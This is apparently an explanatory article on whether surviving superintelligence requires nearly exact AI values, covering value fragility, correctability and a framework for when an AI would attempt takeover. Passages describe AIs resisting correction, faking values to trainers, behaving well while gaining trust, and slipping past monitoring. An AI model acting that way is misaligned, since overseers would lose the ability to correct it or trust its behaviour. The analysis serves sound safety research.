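# Is a narrow alignment target necessary for surviving advanced AI?

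## The claim that survival depends on a narrow alignment target

A well-known argument holds that humanity will probably not survive a highly capable AI unless its goals are almost exactly right. Alignment is how closely an AI's goals and behaviour match what its developers, or humanity, want. The alignment target is the goals or dispositions an AI must have for the outcome to be acceptable, and it is narrow if missing it slightly would be disastrous.

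The width of the target determines how much partial success helps. Developers can shape much of an AI system's behaviour, but they understand its inner workings poorly and seem unlikely to perfectly align the first system that surpasses them. If near misses are fatal, imperfect alignment does almost nothing to help people survive. If the target is wide, people might survive even though the systems' goals are somewhat wrong, and the open question would be how good their future is.

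The argument concerns superintelligence, an AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. According to Clara Collier's critical review *More Was Possible* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), developed the argument with others on mailing lists and in blog posts, mostly between 2005 and 2008. Its most widely read version is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Yudkowsky published in September 2025 with Nate Soares, MIRI's president.

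### Five premises

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that if anyone builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", everyone on Earth will die. Their case comes down to five premises:

1. Someone will build a superintelligence, unless governments step in.
2. Training will give it goals that nobody chose.
3. Nearly all such goals are better served by a world without people.
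4. The superintelligence will be able to act on its goals, whether or not people resist.
5. There is no second try, because the first serious failure is fatal.

Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, finds several reasons in the book to expect that someone will build such an AI: some company executives openly plan to build it and stand to profit, AI that does AI research could speed up the rest of the work, and no law of physics keeps silicon below the level of brains. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025), a shorter statement of the same case, adds a reason to doubt that progress will stall at human level. Within a year, Go programs went from never winning a match against even the worst human professionals to never losing one against the best. Yudkowsky and Soares call for a worldwide halt, so their forecast describes what happens if nobody acts. AI Impacts, a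 research project that catalogues arguments about AI risk, includes the same condition as a separate premise in its own version.

The claim about training starts from the fact that developers do not write down a modern AI's goals. An algorithm adjusts billions of numbers until the system's outputs score well, and no engineer can tell from these numbers what the system will aim at. Yudkowsky and Soares describe such systems in their book as "grown, not crafted". They rely on a comparison with evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever spread an organism's genes, yet it produced humans, who crave ice cream and use contraception.

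*IABIED Book Review* describes a small experiment from 2022, which the book leaves out, that shows the same effect in a machine. Researchers rewarded an AI for reaching a coin in a video game and always placed the coin at the end of the level. When they later put the coin in random places, the AI still ran to the end and rarely got the coin. Going to the coin and going to the end had earned identical scores in training, so nothing in the training favoured the goal the researchers intended.

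MIRI argues that developers could choose a bad goal, as in stories about careless wishes, or fail to instil the goal they chose. It considers the second problem more basic and thinks developers are nowhere near being able to "make wishes". If MIRI is right, they would miss a target of almost any size.

The comparison between evolution and AI training is weak in two respects. Kraus points out that no engineer supervised natural selection, pausing it to run tests and make changes. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), adds that early humans had no concept of genetic fitness that selection could turn into a goal, whereas language models learn concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early, from human text. MIRI replies that a system can pass an ethics test without having the values it tests for. That is true, but it does little to resolve the disagreement.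 Having the concept makes the goal easier to instil, though nobody has measured how much easier.

MIRI describes three ways an AI with strange goals could kill people without malice. It could put the matter and energy in our air, sunlight, water and food to other uses. It could kill people because they are potential rivals, if only because they could build a second superintelligence with different goals. And even if it had nothing to fear from humans, it might build so much machinery so fast that waste heat made the Earth uninhabitable. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AIs care nothing for us and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". The book's online *Resources for Chapter 5* summarizes the argument as the claim that humans are not the most efficient solution to almost any problem.

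Many people who share the general worry about advanced AI do not accept this claim. Collier reports that AI safety advocates widely agree that a superintelligence would be able and inclined to dominate the world, but agree much less on whether extinction would follow.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compares humanity in a conflict with a superintelligence to a cavalry regiment of 1825 facing a modern army. As a minimum, MIRI pictures a superintelligence as a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times human speed, which comes to about two hundred years of thinking every week. MIRI admits that experiments take time however fast anyone thinks, but expects a fast thinker to find ways of needing fewer of them. Kraus replies that intelligence is not the same as power. The book devotes three chapters to a story in which an AI named Sable takes over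 the world, and people could strengthen each barrier that Sable gets past: the security around the AI's own files, the safeguards at biology laboratories, and the monitoring of its messages.

The last premise relies on a distinction between Before and After, which *A non review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reproduces from the book's online material. Developers must align an AI before it is able to kill everyone, and the alignment must still hold in the new conditions once it is able to. Collier objects that this assumes a sharp jump in ability. If progress is continuous, even if it is fast, then work on weaker systems teaches something about stronger ones, and humanity gets more than one try. Yudkowsky denies that his argument depends on a jump, and he has a point. Even if progress is gradual, there is a first day on which an AI could win with near certainty, and no earlier day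 was quite like it. An AI with a ten per cent chance might try and fail, which would warn people without showing them how an AI behaves when it is sure of success. Gradual progress therefore weakens the premise without refuting it. The premise becomes the claim that the last safe systems will not closely resemble the first dangerous one, which may or may not be true.

People who accept much of this still differ widely in their confidence. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction without an aggressive policy response above 90%. The blogger Scott Alexander, who recommends the book to general readers, puts his probability of disaster below 25% in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* (2025).

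### Any goal, and the same means to it

These premises rest on two older ideas. Bostrom gave both their current names in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) and developed them further in his book *Superintelligence* (2014).

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A highly skilled mind could still aim to count the grains of sand on a Philippine island, or to make as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom argues that planning well doesn't require sensible goals, in answer to the objection that anything clever enough would notice that these goals are pointless. He uses the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still plan superbly.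 Similarly, even if there are moral truths that move any fully rational being, a machine might lack the faculty needed to grasp them and still be a formidable planner.

Instrumental convergence is the claim that very different final goals give an agent the same reasons to seek power, resources and self-preservation. An AI that wants to make paperclips will make more if it keeps running, and an AI that wants to cure malaria will cure more patients. Each also has a reason to stop anyone from changing its goal, since a future version with another goal would do less to achieve the current one. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro described such "basic drives" in 2008 as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom also qualifies the idea, noting that an agent might change its own goals on purpose, for example so that others can trust it to keep a bargain.

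Neither of these two ideas supports the conclusion that the target must be tiny. Orthogonality is a claim about which minds are possible, as Bostrom notes in a footnote. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* sets out a weak form, that an agent pursuing paperclips is possible, and a strong form, that such an agent need not be twisted or inefficient. Even the strong form does not address which minds developers will in fact produce. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* traces how the literature shifts between claiming that such a mind could exist and claiming that it is about as likely as any other. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses the analogy of a gun, which people can aim even though it can shoot in any direction.

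Instrumental convergence cannot show how small the set of acceptable goals is, because it applies to good goals as much as to bad ones. It gives an AI a reason to seek power, but other reasons may outweigh it. Carlsmith notes that the standard argument for takeover, in which AI systems gain control of the world in a way that humans did not authorise and cannot reverse, works about equally well for an AI whose long-term values are perfect. Several authors have tried to prove mathematically that most goals favour power-seeking. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* sets out five challenges to these results.

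MIRI compares humanity's position to holding a ticket in a lottery where most tickets lose, because most possible AI goals would be very bad for us. But developers do not pick goals at random. They train towards some and away from others, so the odds depend on how well they aim as well as on how many goals are acceptable. The pessimistic conclusion would still follow if very few goals were acceptable, or if developers aimed so badly that they would miss even a large set of acceptable goals. Yudkowsky's 2009 essay on the fragility of human values is the usual source for the first argument, while the book mostly makes the second. The two arguments call for different remedies, because better training methods would let developers hit a large target long before they could hit a tiny one.

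### Three targets

How narrow the target is depends on what people want the AI to be. The narrowest is what Yudkowsky calls a sovereign AI, whose values are exactly right, so that people could trust it to pursue its own goals without limit and without accepting correction. Nobody could overrule such an AI, so any error in its values would be permanent.

Reliable obedience is a less demanding target than perfect values. A corrigible AI does what people tell it and accepts correction and shutdown, even if it has odd tastes or poor judgement about what makes a life go well. Carlsmith thinks developers should aim for this, and argues that it tolerates more error because the AI has to be safe only at the tasks and in the surroundings where people use it. Yudkowsky and Soares, as he understands them, agree that it is the better goal for now. In the book's *Resources for Chapter 10*, they define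 success as getting useful work out of a superintelligence reliably and without a catastrophe, which doesn't require perfect values. They still expect the attempt to fail, because almost any goal gives an AI some reason to resist correction. Saying that nobody needs a perfect AI therefore doesn't refute the book, since Yudkowsky and Soares can agree and keep their conclusion.

The least demanding target is an AI with no reason to destroy humanity. People meet this standard towards one another most of the time. They disagree about values and resist being killed or brainwashed, but, as Carlsmith observes, they are not currently trying to wipe everyone out. To meet the standard, an AI must also have no plans that would kill people as a by-product, and indifference to people does not ensure that. In MIRI's example, a builder has nothing against the crabgrass on a construction site, but the crabgrass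 still dies.

An AI that meets one of the three targets may also miss another. A sovereign AI with perfect values would refuse an order to shut down, so it would not be obedient. An obedient AI could do terrible things if its owner ordered them. An AI with no reason to kill anybody might still treat people abominably. Alexander describes one of the book's deliberately crude examples, a chatbot called Mink whose training rewards it for keeping users talking. Once superintelligent, Mink has a strong reason to keep humans alive, but it puts them in cages and makes them chat around the clock and constantly express delight.

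### Four outcomes

Would the people in Mink's cages have survived? The answer depends on where one draws the line, and authors draw it in different places. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats literal extinction and the collapse of civilisation separately, as members of a larger family of endpoints. For the narrow-target claim, four outcomes need keeping apart:

- Extinction: nobody is left.
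- Near-extinction: a remnant lives on, too small or too damaged to sustain a civilisation.
- Loss of autonomy: many people are alive, but AI systems decide how they live.
- Loss of political control: AI systems settle the direction of the world, while individuals still choose their work, their company and their beliefs.

Survival means that humanity avoids extinction or near-extinction and that people can still make meaningful choices about their lives. By that definition, Mink's captives have not survived. If people lose political control but keep their personal freedom, that counts as survival, and the other three outcomes are catastrophes.

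Many people would also call the loss of political control a catastrophe. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) defines existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which a permanent loss of control could bring about without killing anyone. His argument does separate disempowerment from catastrophe, since one premise is that power-seeking by AI will scale to the full disempowerment of humanity and another is that this disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe. He first put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later at more than 10%. Those figures include outcomes other than extinction, so setting them beside MIRI's 90% makes the two sides look more comparable than they are.

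History offers some support for the view that humanity could lose control and still survive. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* notes that powerful countries have dominated weaker ones without wiping them out, and that most colonised countries eventually became independent. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because conquest often killed a large part of the conquered population, and the conquerors had human needs and scruples that an AI might not share. Alexander mentions a gentler possibility, in which humanity fades into the background as kings and nobles did in the modern era, many of whom went on living quite comfortably.

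### Necessary for what?

The claim that a narrow target is necessary for survival is much stronger than the claim that it is necessary for a good future. An AI could leave people free and comfortable on one planet and spend the rest of the reachable universe on something worthless. Humanity would survive, but by many people's standards it would lose nearly everything it might have had. So even a sound argument that slightly wrong values would waste most of the future would not show that they would kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares name both losses in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, where they say that a rush to superintelligence would ruin hopeful dreams and kill people alive today. Some people also don't think a good future requires human survival. *IABIED Book Review* describes a camp of "successionists", who would accept human extinction if a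 worthy successor species came after it.

Hitting the target also doesn't guarantee safety. AI Impacts lists an argument in which some people gain far more power, AI does exactly what they want, and the result is catastrophic by everyone else's standards. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research group Forethought, names human takeover and new weapons, along with misaligned AI, as dangers of rapid progress. A perfectly obedient AI would not prevent a human takeover or the development of new weapons if the wrong person gave the orders. The narrow-target claim can therefore be true even if alignment isn't enough for survival, and a world that falls to human tyranny is not evidence for the claim.

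Yudkowsky and Soares are arguing about what will very probably happen, so a one-in-a-million chance of surviving a misaligned superintelligence would not undermine their case. A single coherent story in which people survive would refute only the stricter claim that a narrow target is necessary without exception. AI Impacts says in *Argument for AI x-risk from effective malign agents* that whether such an argument succeeds is a quantitative question. It depends on how far an AI's goals differ from ours, how much more capable the AI is, and how easily it can do damage.

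Nine cases test the premises. Three of them test the claim that nearly all unchosen goals are better served without people. They are a formal model of how much is lost through a small error in values, a scenario in which an indifferent or slightly kind AI leaves humans alone, and a legal proposal that would make it in an AI's interest to deal with people. A model of an AI's incentives and a calculation that combines several imperfect safeguards both challenge the assumption that a superintelligence can act on its goals whatever people do. A proposal to build AIs that follow instructions instead of sharing human values tests the premise about training, as does the record of how misaligned agents behaved in 2025 and 2026. Political decisions to stop or slow development challenge the prediction that someone will build a superintelligence. The plan to have early AIs align their successors challenges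 the idea that there is no second try, because it replaces one large step with a series of smaller ones.

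## Whether a small error in an AI's values ruins the outcome

The case for expecting a terrible future from an AI with almost the right values starts with Yudkowsky's January 2009 blog post *Value is Fragile*. He argues that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by goals inherited in detail from human morality.

Yudkowsky's best-known example is a mind with every human value except boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over. It finds the best experience it can and replays it until the end of time, across all the space it can reach. Another mind enjoys the feeling of having made a discovery or helped a friend, but does not care whether it really has. A third makes real discoveries but places no value on conscious experience, so nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky is unsure whether the third mind is possible. He thinks that more than one omission,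 though not every one, would do this much damage.

Yudkowsky argues that a clever mind need not get bored, because human boredom is a peculiar product of evolution. A mind that maximises some quantity has a reason to explore only while exploring helps it get more of that quantity. After that, it does best by repeating the most successful option it has found.

The post is about how good the future would be, whoever or whatever shapes it, and none of these examples is about killing people. Yudkowsky says he would welcome a galaxy of strange beings with aims he could never understand, but he expects such a future only if something with values descended from ours steers towards it.

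Carlsmith finds that readers easily take a broader lesson from Yudkowsky's work, that extreme optimisation for slightly wrong values tends to lead to a worthless or horrible future. In its general form, value fragility is the claim that when two agents' values differ slightly, a future optimised very hard for one agent's values will be worth little by the other's. An AI might therefore see just as little value in a future optimised for human values, which affects its reasons to take over.

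Whether value is fragile is a separate question from whether similar minds reach similar values after reflection. People have untidy and partly conflicting desires, and AIs might too, so either might settle on definite values only after long thought. Two similar minds could then end up with different values, because small accidents decide how each one resolves its conflicts. If that happens but value isn't fragile, the differences do little harm. If value is fragile but many different minds converge on the same values after reflection, developers would only have to give an AI approximately the right values, and its own reflection would correct the remaining errors. The outlook is worst if value is fragile and similar minds diverge as they reflect.

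Carlsmith considers "extremal Goodhart" the closest thing he has seen to a formal argument for fragility. It is a variant of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it. Two sets of values may agree about ordinary choices but disagree at the extremes. For example, classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, can support many of the same charities as negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering. But with complete power over the universe, classical utilitarians would fill it with bliss, while negative utilitarians would empty it. Carlsmith does not think the argument is airtight, because it does not explain when and why the agreement breaks down.

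### A model of missing values

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, give a precise answer for one kind of error. They describe the world by L attributes, and a human's utility U rises whenever any of them rises. Raising an attribute uses limited resources, so once these run out, the only way to raise one attribute is to lower another. Each attribute also has a lowest possible level. The human can change the world only through a robot, which receives a proxy utility function that depends on only J of the attributes, where J < L. The robot then keeps improving the world according to the proxy.

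Their example is a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality. At first the system raises total utility. Later the total levels off and falls, because the system diverts more and more of the users' limited attention from diversity and well-being. The same happens whichever two attributes the designers choose.

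Under the first theorem, if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible level. If one of them were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and get a higher score, so the state would not be final.

An attribute's lowest level might be quite tolerable, and the first theorem alone therefore does not predict a disaster. The second gives the conditions for one. However low a level of utility one names, the robot will eventually push the human below it if two conditions hold:

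- Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Formally, for every level u, the set of feasible states with utility of at least u is compact, meaning closed and bounded.
- At least one attribute missing from the proxy can fall far enough to do that much damage.

The result holds however the robot optimises, as long as it continues to do so. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, under some technical assumptions, the first condition holds if each further unit of resources spent on an attribute adds less utility than the last, and eventually almost none. Many things people value seem to work like this. For example, more food adds little utility once nobody is hungry.

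### Ten units and two goods

A smaller example shows how these conditions affect the outcome. Suppose ten units of resources must be split between two goods, x and y, and people would do best with five units of each. An AI that knows only about x will change the split from (5, 5) to (10, 0).

If the true value is √x + √y, a large amount of one good partly makes up for a lack of the other. The move lowers the value from 4.47 to 3.16, so people keep about 71% of it. If the true value is the product xy, the move lowers it from 25 to zero. If the true value is x + y, people lose nothing. The AI has the same gap in its values and does the same thing in all three cases, but the damage ranges from none to total because it depends on how well one good can replace the other.

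The damage also depends on how far the AI optimizes. The table gives the share of the best possible value that people keep if it stops early.

| The AI stops at | Value is √x + √y | Value is xy |
|---|---|---|
| (6, 4) | 99% | 96% |
| (8, 2) | 95% | 64% |
| (9, 1) | 89% | 36% |
| (10, 0) | 71% | 0% |

An AI that pursues x mildly does almost no harm under either formula, and the last unit it takes from y does more harm than any earlier one. The AI may do good at first if some resources are unused. Starting from (2, 2), it can raise x to 8 without touching y, and the product rises from 4 to 16 before falling to zero as the AI takes y. With the square roots, even (10, 0) is better than (2, 2), so people would end up better off than they began even though the AI ignored half of what they care about.

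All this assumes that x and y compete for the same ten units. If they did not, the AI would have no reason to reduce y. If making x required some y, the AI would have a reason to preserve y for as long as it was needed.

These percentages depend on the scale used to measure value. Squaring √x + √y would leave the ranking of outcomes unchanged but turn 71% into 50%. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) defines a scale using gambles. Under its definition, the best future is more than twice as good as another if a 50–50 gamble between the best future and near-term extinction is better than getting the other future for certain. If extinction counts as zero, keeping 71% therefore means that (10, 0) is exactly as good as a gamble with a 71% chance of (5, 5) and a 29% chance of extinction. People who agree about what an AI would do could still disagree about whether that loss is tolerable.

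### Correcting the AI as it goes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that people can avoid the loss without giving the robot a complete list of their values. One way is to make the robot leave every attribute outside its proxy unchanged, so that any gain measured by the proxy is a real gain. They concede that this is hard to do when the set of things to leave alone is large and unknown.

The other way is to let the human look at the world at regular intervals and either replace the proxy or switch the robot off. An off switch alone does not achieve much, because in the worst case the robot wrecks something outside the proxy for a tiny gain, and the only safe policy is to switch it off at once, which produces nothing. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore also assume that the robot is efficient, so that it lowers other attributes only to free resources for the ones in its proxy. The human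 can then fill the proxy with the attributes that currently yield the most utility per unit of resources. Utility increases as long as each step is small enough.

In the two-goods example with value xy, a human who saw the world at (8, 2) would tell the AI to pursue y, because another unit of y is worth about four times as much there as another unit of x. The human would stop the AI at (5, 5), where the two are worth the same. The AI never needs to know about both goods, as long as the human knows which one matters more.

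If the robot accepts new proxies and leaves attributes outside the current proxy alone, the process even reaches the best possible state. At each step, the proxy contains the attributes that yield the most and the least utility per unit of resources, so the robot moves resources from where they add little utility to where they add a lot.

These results nearly reverse the pessimistic conclusion, but they depend on conditions that a superintelligence might break. The AI must not change the world faster than people can react, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell stress that it must not hinder people from changing its goal. MIRI expects a superintelligence to break both conditions. Where the conditions of the proof hold, people can survive and even benefit from an AI with seriously incomplete values, so the main task becomes keeping it correctable rather than getting its values right. If AI gains influence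 gradually, much depends on whether people can correct its errors faster than its influence grows.

### How exact the values have to be

The robot in the model ignores some human values completely. Katja Grace, who writes for AI Impacts, doubts in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) that modern training produces errors of that kind. She points out that Yudkowsky's examples set one component of value to zero. Human faces are fragile by that standard too, because a face without a nose looks badly wrong, yet programs that generate faces almost never leave out the nose. A child drawing a face from memory might leave it out, just as a person writing down human values from memory might forget boredom. Grace guesses that writing values down this way was closer to the plan in 2009.

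An AI that learns from many examples seems more likely to get everything slightly wrong. It might have a slightly different concept of justice, or care a little too much about satisfaction compared with joy. Grace says she cannot describe an error of this size that would be an absolute disaster.

The two-goods example supports her. Suppose the AI knows about both goods but gives x twice the weight it should. Under the square-root formula, it chooses (8, 2), and people keep 95% of the value. Under the product formula, where doubling the weight means maximising x²y, it chooses roughly (6.7, 3.3), and people keep 89%. If it overweights x by only 20%, the loss is less than 1% under either formula. So even under the product formula, where people get no value if the AI forgets y, they keep most of the value when it undervalues y by these amounts.

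If an AI's values are never more than slightly wrong about any outcome, they do little damage, however hard the AI optimises. Suppose its estimate of the value of every possible outcome is wrong by at most a small amount ε. The outcome it ranks highest can then be at most 2ε worse than the truly best one, because it can have overrated the first by at most ε and underrated the second by at most ε.

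But "everywhere" includes outcomes unlike anything in the training data. Developers can check an AI's values only on cases they can think of, and an AI that searches hard enough will find others. Face generators don't remove this worry, because they produce typical faces. When researchers search for an image that makes part of an image-recognition network respond as strongly as possible, they tend to get noisy patterns that no person would recognise. Similarly, an AI that searched every possible future for the highest-scoring one would be much more likely to end up with the equivalent of noise than an AI that, like the face generator, aimed for a typically good result.

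An error can also look small when it isn't. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent gets a large reward, M, for reaching its real goal, but then has to spend a very long time in an ordinary state. Another state is useful only as a means to the goal. If a flawed reward function gives the agent a reward of M/20 for each step in that state, the agent does best by staying there and never reaching the goal.

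This does not contradict the bound. An error of M/20 is small compared with M, but the agent chooses by the average it gets per step. By that measure the error is large, because the long wait means that pursuing the goal brings in less than M/20 per step. Similarly, a person who came to love money slightly for its own sake might never spend any if spending it meant years of poverty.

How fragile value is, meaning how much a small error in an AI's values worsens the outcome, depends on which part of the values is wrong, how one measures the size of the error, and what happens afterwards. Two people can agree about how wrong an AI's values are and still disagree about fragility, because one imagines a single AI that maximises its objective without limit while the other imagines many systems that people keep adjusting.

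Grace also argues that human values are a region rather than a point. People would probably still differ after reflecting, and even one person might reach different values depending on how the reflection went. An AI with values inside this region would be no worse, on average, than leaving the long-run future to some other human. A larger region around it contains values that incentives can keep in line, just as most malicious people do little harm because they wouldn't benefit from it. Grace expects this outer region to be smaller for more capable minds. She says nobody knows how close to human values is close enough.

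She does name one way the error might be large. An AI that understood its situation could pretend to have the values its trainers wanted, while its real values could be almost anything. Fragility would then hardly matter, because the AI would miss even a wide target.

### The charge that the argument proves too much

If another person's values count as close enough, an argument that every small error in values ruins the outcome must be flawed. The economist Robin Hanson makes a related complaint about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), a post on his blog, Overcoming Bias. The book warns that nobody can predict what a trained AI will want. Hanson objects that selection and culture will also change what our descendants want in ways we cannot predict, and that they will be much more powerful than anyone who stays as we are now. By the book's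 reasoning, he argues, they would kill anyone who stays like us, and we ought to prevent them from existing.

Some people have replied to Hanson that AI might change faster than other descendants. He answers that human culture changes quickly too, and that he doesn't see why calendar time should matter more than how much the creatures live through. He also thinks people can probably learn something from training about what a mind will want later. And he doubts that they can influence AIs only at the start, since there might be a long period in which they observe how AIs behave and reward them accordingly.

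Carlsmith extends the objection from descendants to people alive today. The argument from extremal Goodhart includes no threshold for how different two agents must be, so it seems to apply between humans. Some of his friends would be content with a universe that repeated the best experience forever, or with a life of blissful illusions, and Yudkowsky treats both as ruined futures in his post. Taken literally, the argument even applies between a person and their later self, since reading a book or falling in love might change their values slightly. Carlsmith says this is not Yudkowsky's view, but he thinks the premises tend to support it.

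This conclusion may not follow if people would converge on the same values after enough reflection, or if their selfish desires are easy to satisfy, which would leave most resources for aims that everyone shares. Carlsmith regards both as convenient hypotheses that still need a defence. He also asks why, if the second is true, developers couldn't build AIs whose desires are easy to satisfy too.

The best reply to Hanson comes from a commenter on his post, who argues that valuable things last because people who care about them deliberately create others who will care about them too. An engine's design can survive some changes, even though most ways of banging iron together do not produce an engine. Engineers pick the changes that work, whereas random changes to the blueprint would certainly ruin it.

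That answers Hanson for ordinary descendants, and it fits Yudkowsky's 2009 post, in which he welcomes change guided by good values. But it does not show that AIs are different, because their developers are also trying to pass on values. The disagreement is about whether training an AI is more like engineering or more like random change. MIRI thinks developers cannot understand the inner workings of the AIs they build, while Grace thinks the results suggest they are doing fairly well.

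The reply has less force against Carlsmith, whose puzzle is about adults who already differ and yet live together. In his view, they can do so without sharing the same values because nobody has complete power, and laws, incentives and the strength of others mean that people do not have to find out what their neighbours would do with it. Any mind, human or not, would be frightening if it became dictator of the universe and optimised as hard as it could, so much of the problem lies in the balance of power. Carlsmith warns against taking too much comfort from this, since AI could destroy the balance, and a balance among AIs that care nothing for people would not protect people.

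A commenter on Carlsmith's essay argues that if adding powerful agents with different values always made existing people worse off, ordinary population growth would be bad for them too. The commenter doubts that anyone would be better off, even selfishly, in a world of 800 million people than in one of eight billion, although each person in the smaller world would have a larger share of the power. Newcomers could still make existing people worse off if they were warlike or formed a natural coalition against everyone else.

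### What survival requires

In the model, human survival is one or two attributes among many. If the proxy leaves them out, and people need resources that the AI could use for something else, the AI drives those attributes to their lowest level, which is extinction. Including them in the proxy helps but does not guarantee safety, because the AI may still sacrifice human lives if that gains it enough of something else in its proxy. The chatbot Mink fails in another way, by keeping people alive but ignoring their freedom.

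For people to survive in the full sense, such an AI would have to give great weight to their lives and to their ability to make meaningful choices. That is much less than having to value everything that makes a future good, although "meaningful choices" would be hard to define exactly. An AI that never understood boredom, beauty or justice could still leave people alone to act on their own ideas about them.

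A good future requires more than survival, even if no AI is hostile. *No Easy Eutopia* describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy people who are free to live almost as they like, where war has ended and animals suffer very little. Forethought argues that even this world could miss most of the value that was possible. Its population might be tiny compared with what a galaxy could support, or people might own digital minds and give them much worse lives than those minds could have had.

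Forethought suggests thinking of a future's value as the product of many such factors, as in the fragile case of the two-goods example. If ten factors each reach 90% of their ideal level, the future has about 35% of its ideal value. That is well below the 50% that Forethought requires of a "mostly-great" future, even though everyone in it could still be alive and free.

Forethought admits that this view isn't intuitively obvious. If it is right, we should prefer a 60–40 gamble between a near-best future and extinction to many futures that seem wonderful, even if those futures were guaranteed. Anyone who would refuse the gamble values survival much more than this view implies, and so has less reason to think that a small error in an AI's values would ruin everything.

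## When an AI with imperfect values would try to take over, and what partial control changes

An AI with slightly wrong values can ruin the future only if it has the power to shape it. If people don't hand over that power, the AI has to take it, and trying to do so has drawbacks and risks even for a very capable AI. Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024) sets out when the attempt would be worthwhile for the AI.

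An AI would aim to take over only if it can make plans and stick to them, considers takeover among those plans, and cares about some result in the world far enough ahead for takeover to help. An AI that only wants to fetch a coffee within five minutes would gain nothing from taking over next year. Carlsmith expects developers to build AIs that meet these conditions, because a good assistant has to plan and get results, though he finds the case for long-term goals weaker. A company that wants an AI to make money over the next year doesn't need it to care about what happens afterward.

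### Five factors

An AI that meets the conditions compares its favourite takeover plan with its best peaceful option. Carlsmith breaks the comparison into five factors:

- Satisfaction with the best peaceful option: how much the AI values what it gets if it does not try to take over.
- Ambition: how much it values the world it would control after a successful takeover. This depends on which kind of takeover is possible. Somebody who would happily accept a flourishing kingdom might not want one that they first had to destroy with nuclear weapons.
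- Inhibition: how much it dislikes what it would have to do along the way, such as lying or killing. A person may want the money in a bank and still refuse to steal it.
- Chance of success: how likely the AI thinks it is to win if it tries.
- Aversion to failure: how much it dislikes the outcome in which it tries and loses.

Carlsmith thinks the classic argument for AI takeover, as Bostrom and Yudkowsky make it, depends very little on the first two factors because it assumes that takeover is extremely easy and that many routes lead to it. Under those assumptions, any ambition at all is enough to motivate an attempt. If success is almost certain, the AI can ignore the consequences of failure. If there are many routes, at least one will probably avoid everything the AI refuses to do. For example, an AI that would never kill anyone might have no objection to designing another system that would.

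Bostrom's example of an AI whose task is to make at least one paperclip depends heavily on the assumption that takeover carries almost no risk. The AI takes over the world to keep checking that the paperclip exists. Carlsmith points out that this plan would be much less attractive if it carried even a 1% risk that people would shut the AI down and destroy its only paperclip.

### A threshold for trying

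Suppose a successful takeover is worth 1 to the AI, a failed one is worth 0, and the AI's best peaceful option is worth S on the same scale. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, it is worth p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p on average. An AI without inhibitions therefore tries to take over only if p is greater than S.

For example, S might be 0.99 for a contented AI and 0.2 for a discontented one. The contented AI might have modest wishes, so that a small share of the world's resources gives it nearly everything it wants.

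| Chance of success | Contented AI (S = 0.99) | Discontented AI (S = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | stays peaceful | stays peaceful |
| 50% | stays peaceful | tries |
| 98% | stays peaceful | tries |
| 99.9% | tries | tries |

At a 98% chance of success, the contented AI still has more to lose than to gain from attempting a takeover. At 99.9%, it tries, although it expects to gain only 0.009, because failure is so unlikely that even a small benefit outweighs the risk. Its contentment therefore protects people only while takeover is at least slightly risky.

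S reflects three of the factors because it measures where the value of peace falls on a scale from failure (0) to success (1). Suppose an AI values success at 100, peace at 60 and failure at 50. S is then 0.2. If failure were worth 0, S would be 0.6, and if failure were worth −300, S would be 0.9. The worse failure is for the AI, the better its chance of success must be before it will gamble, even though it values peace the same in each case.

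Inhibition raises the threshold further. If the AI's dislike of the necessary steps reduces the value of success to 1 − c, it tries only if p(1 − c) is greater than S. For the contented AI, c = 0.02 rules out an attempt even if success is certain, because 0.98 is less than 0.99. For the discontented AI, c would have to be at least 0.8. A mild distaste for deception or violence can therefore deter an AI that already likes the peaceful option.

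But c depends on the route to takeover. If the AI finds a route that involves nothing it dislikes, c is zero for that route and gives no protection. Carlsmith thinks that if an AI could take over only by a few specific means, such as lying to people or hacking data centres, even fairly imprecise training against those behaviours might be enough to stop it.

The calculation treats the choice as now or never, but an AI might also wait. If it has a 10% chance of taking over today and expects a 90% chance after a few years of gaining people's trust, it may behave perfectly for now. Similarly, a commenter on Carlsmith's essay expects that if people try to make an AI's best plan harmless, it will instead choose plans that look harmless and tilt the balance in its favour. Good behaviour below the threshold is therefore weak evidence about what the AI would do above it.

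### Fragile values and hard takeovers

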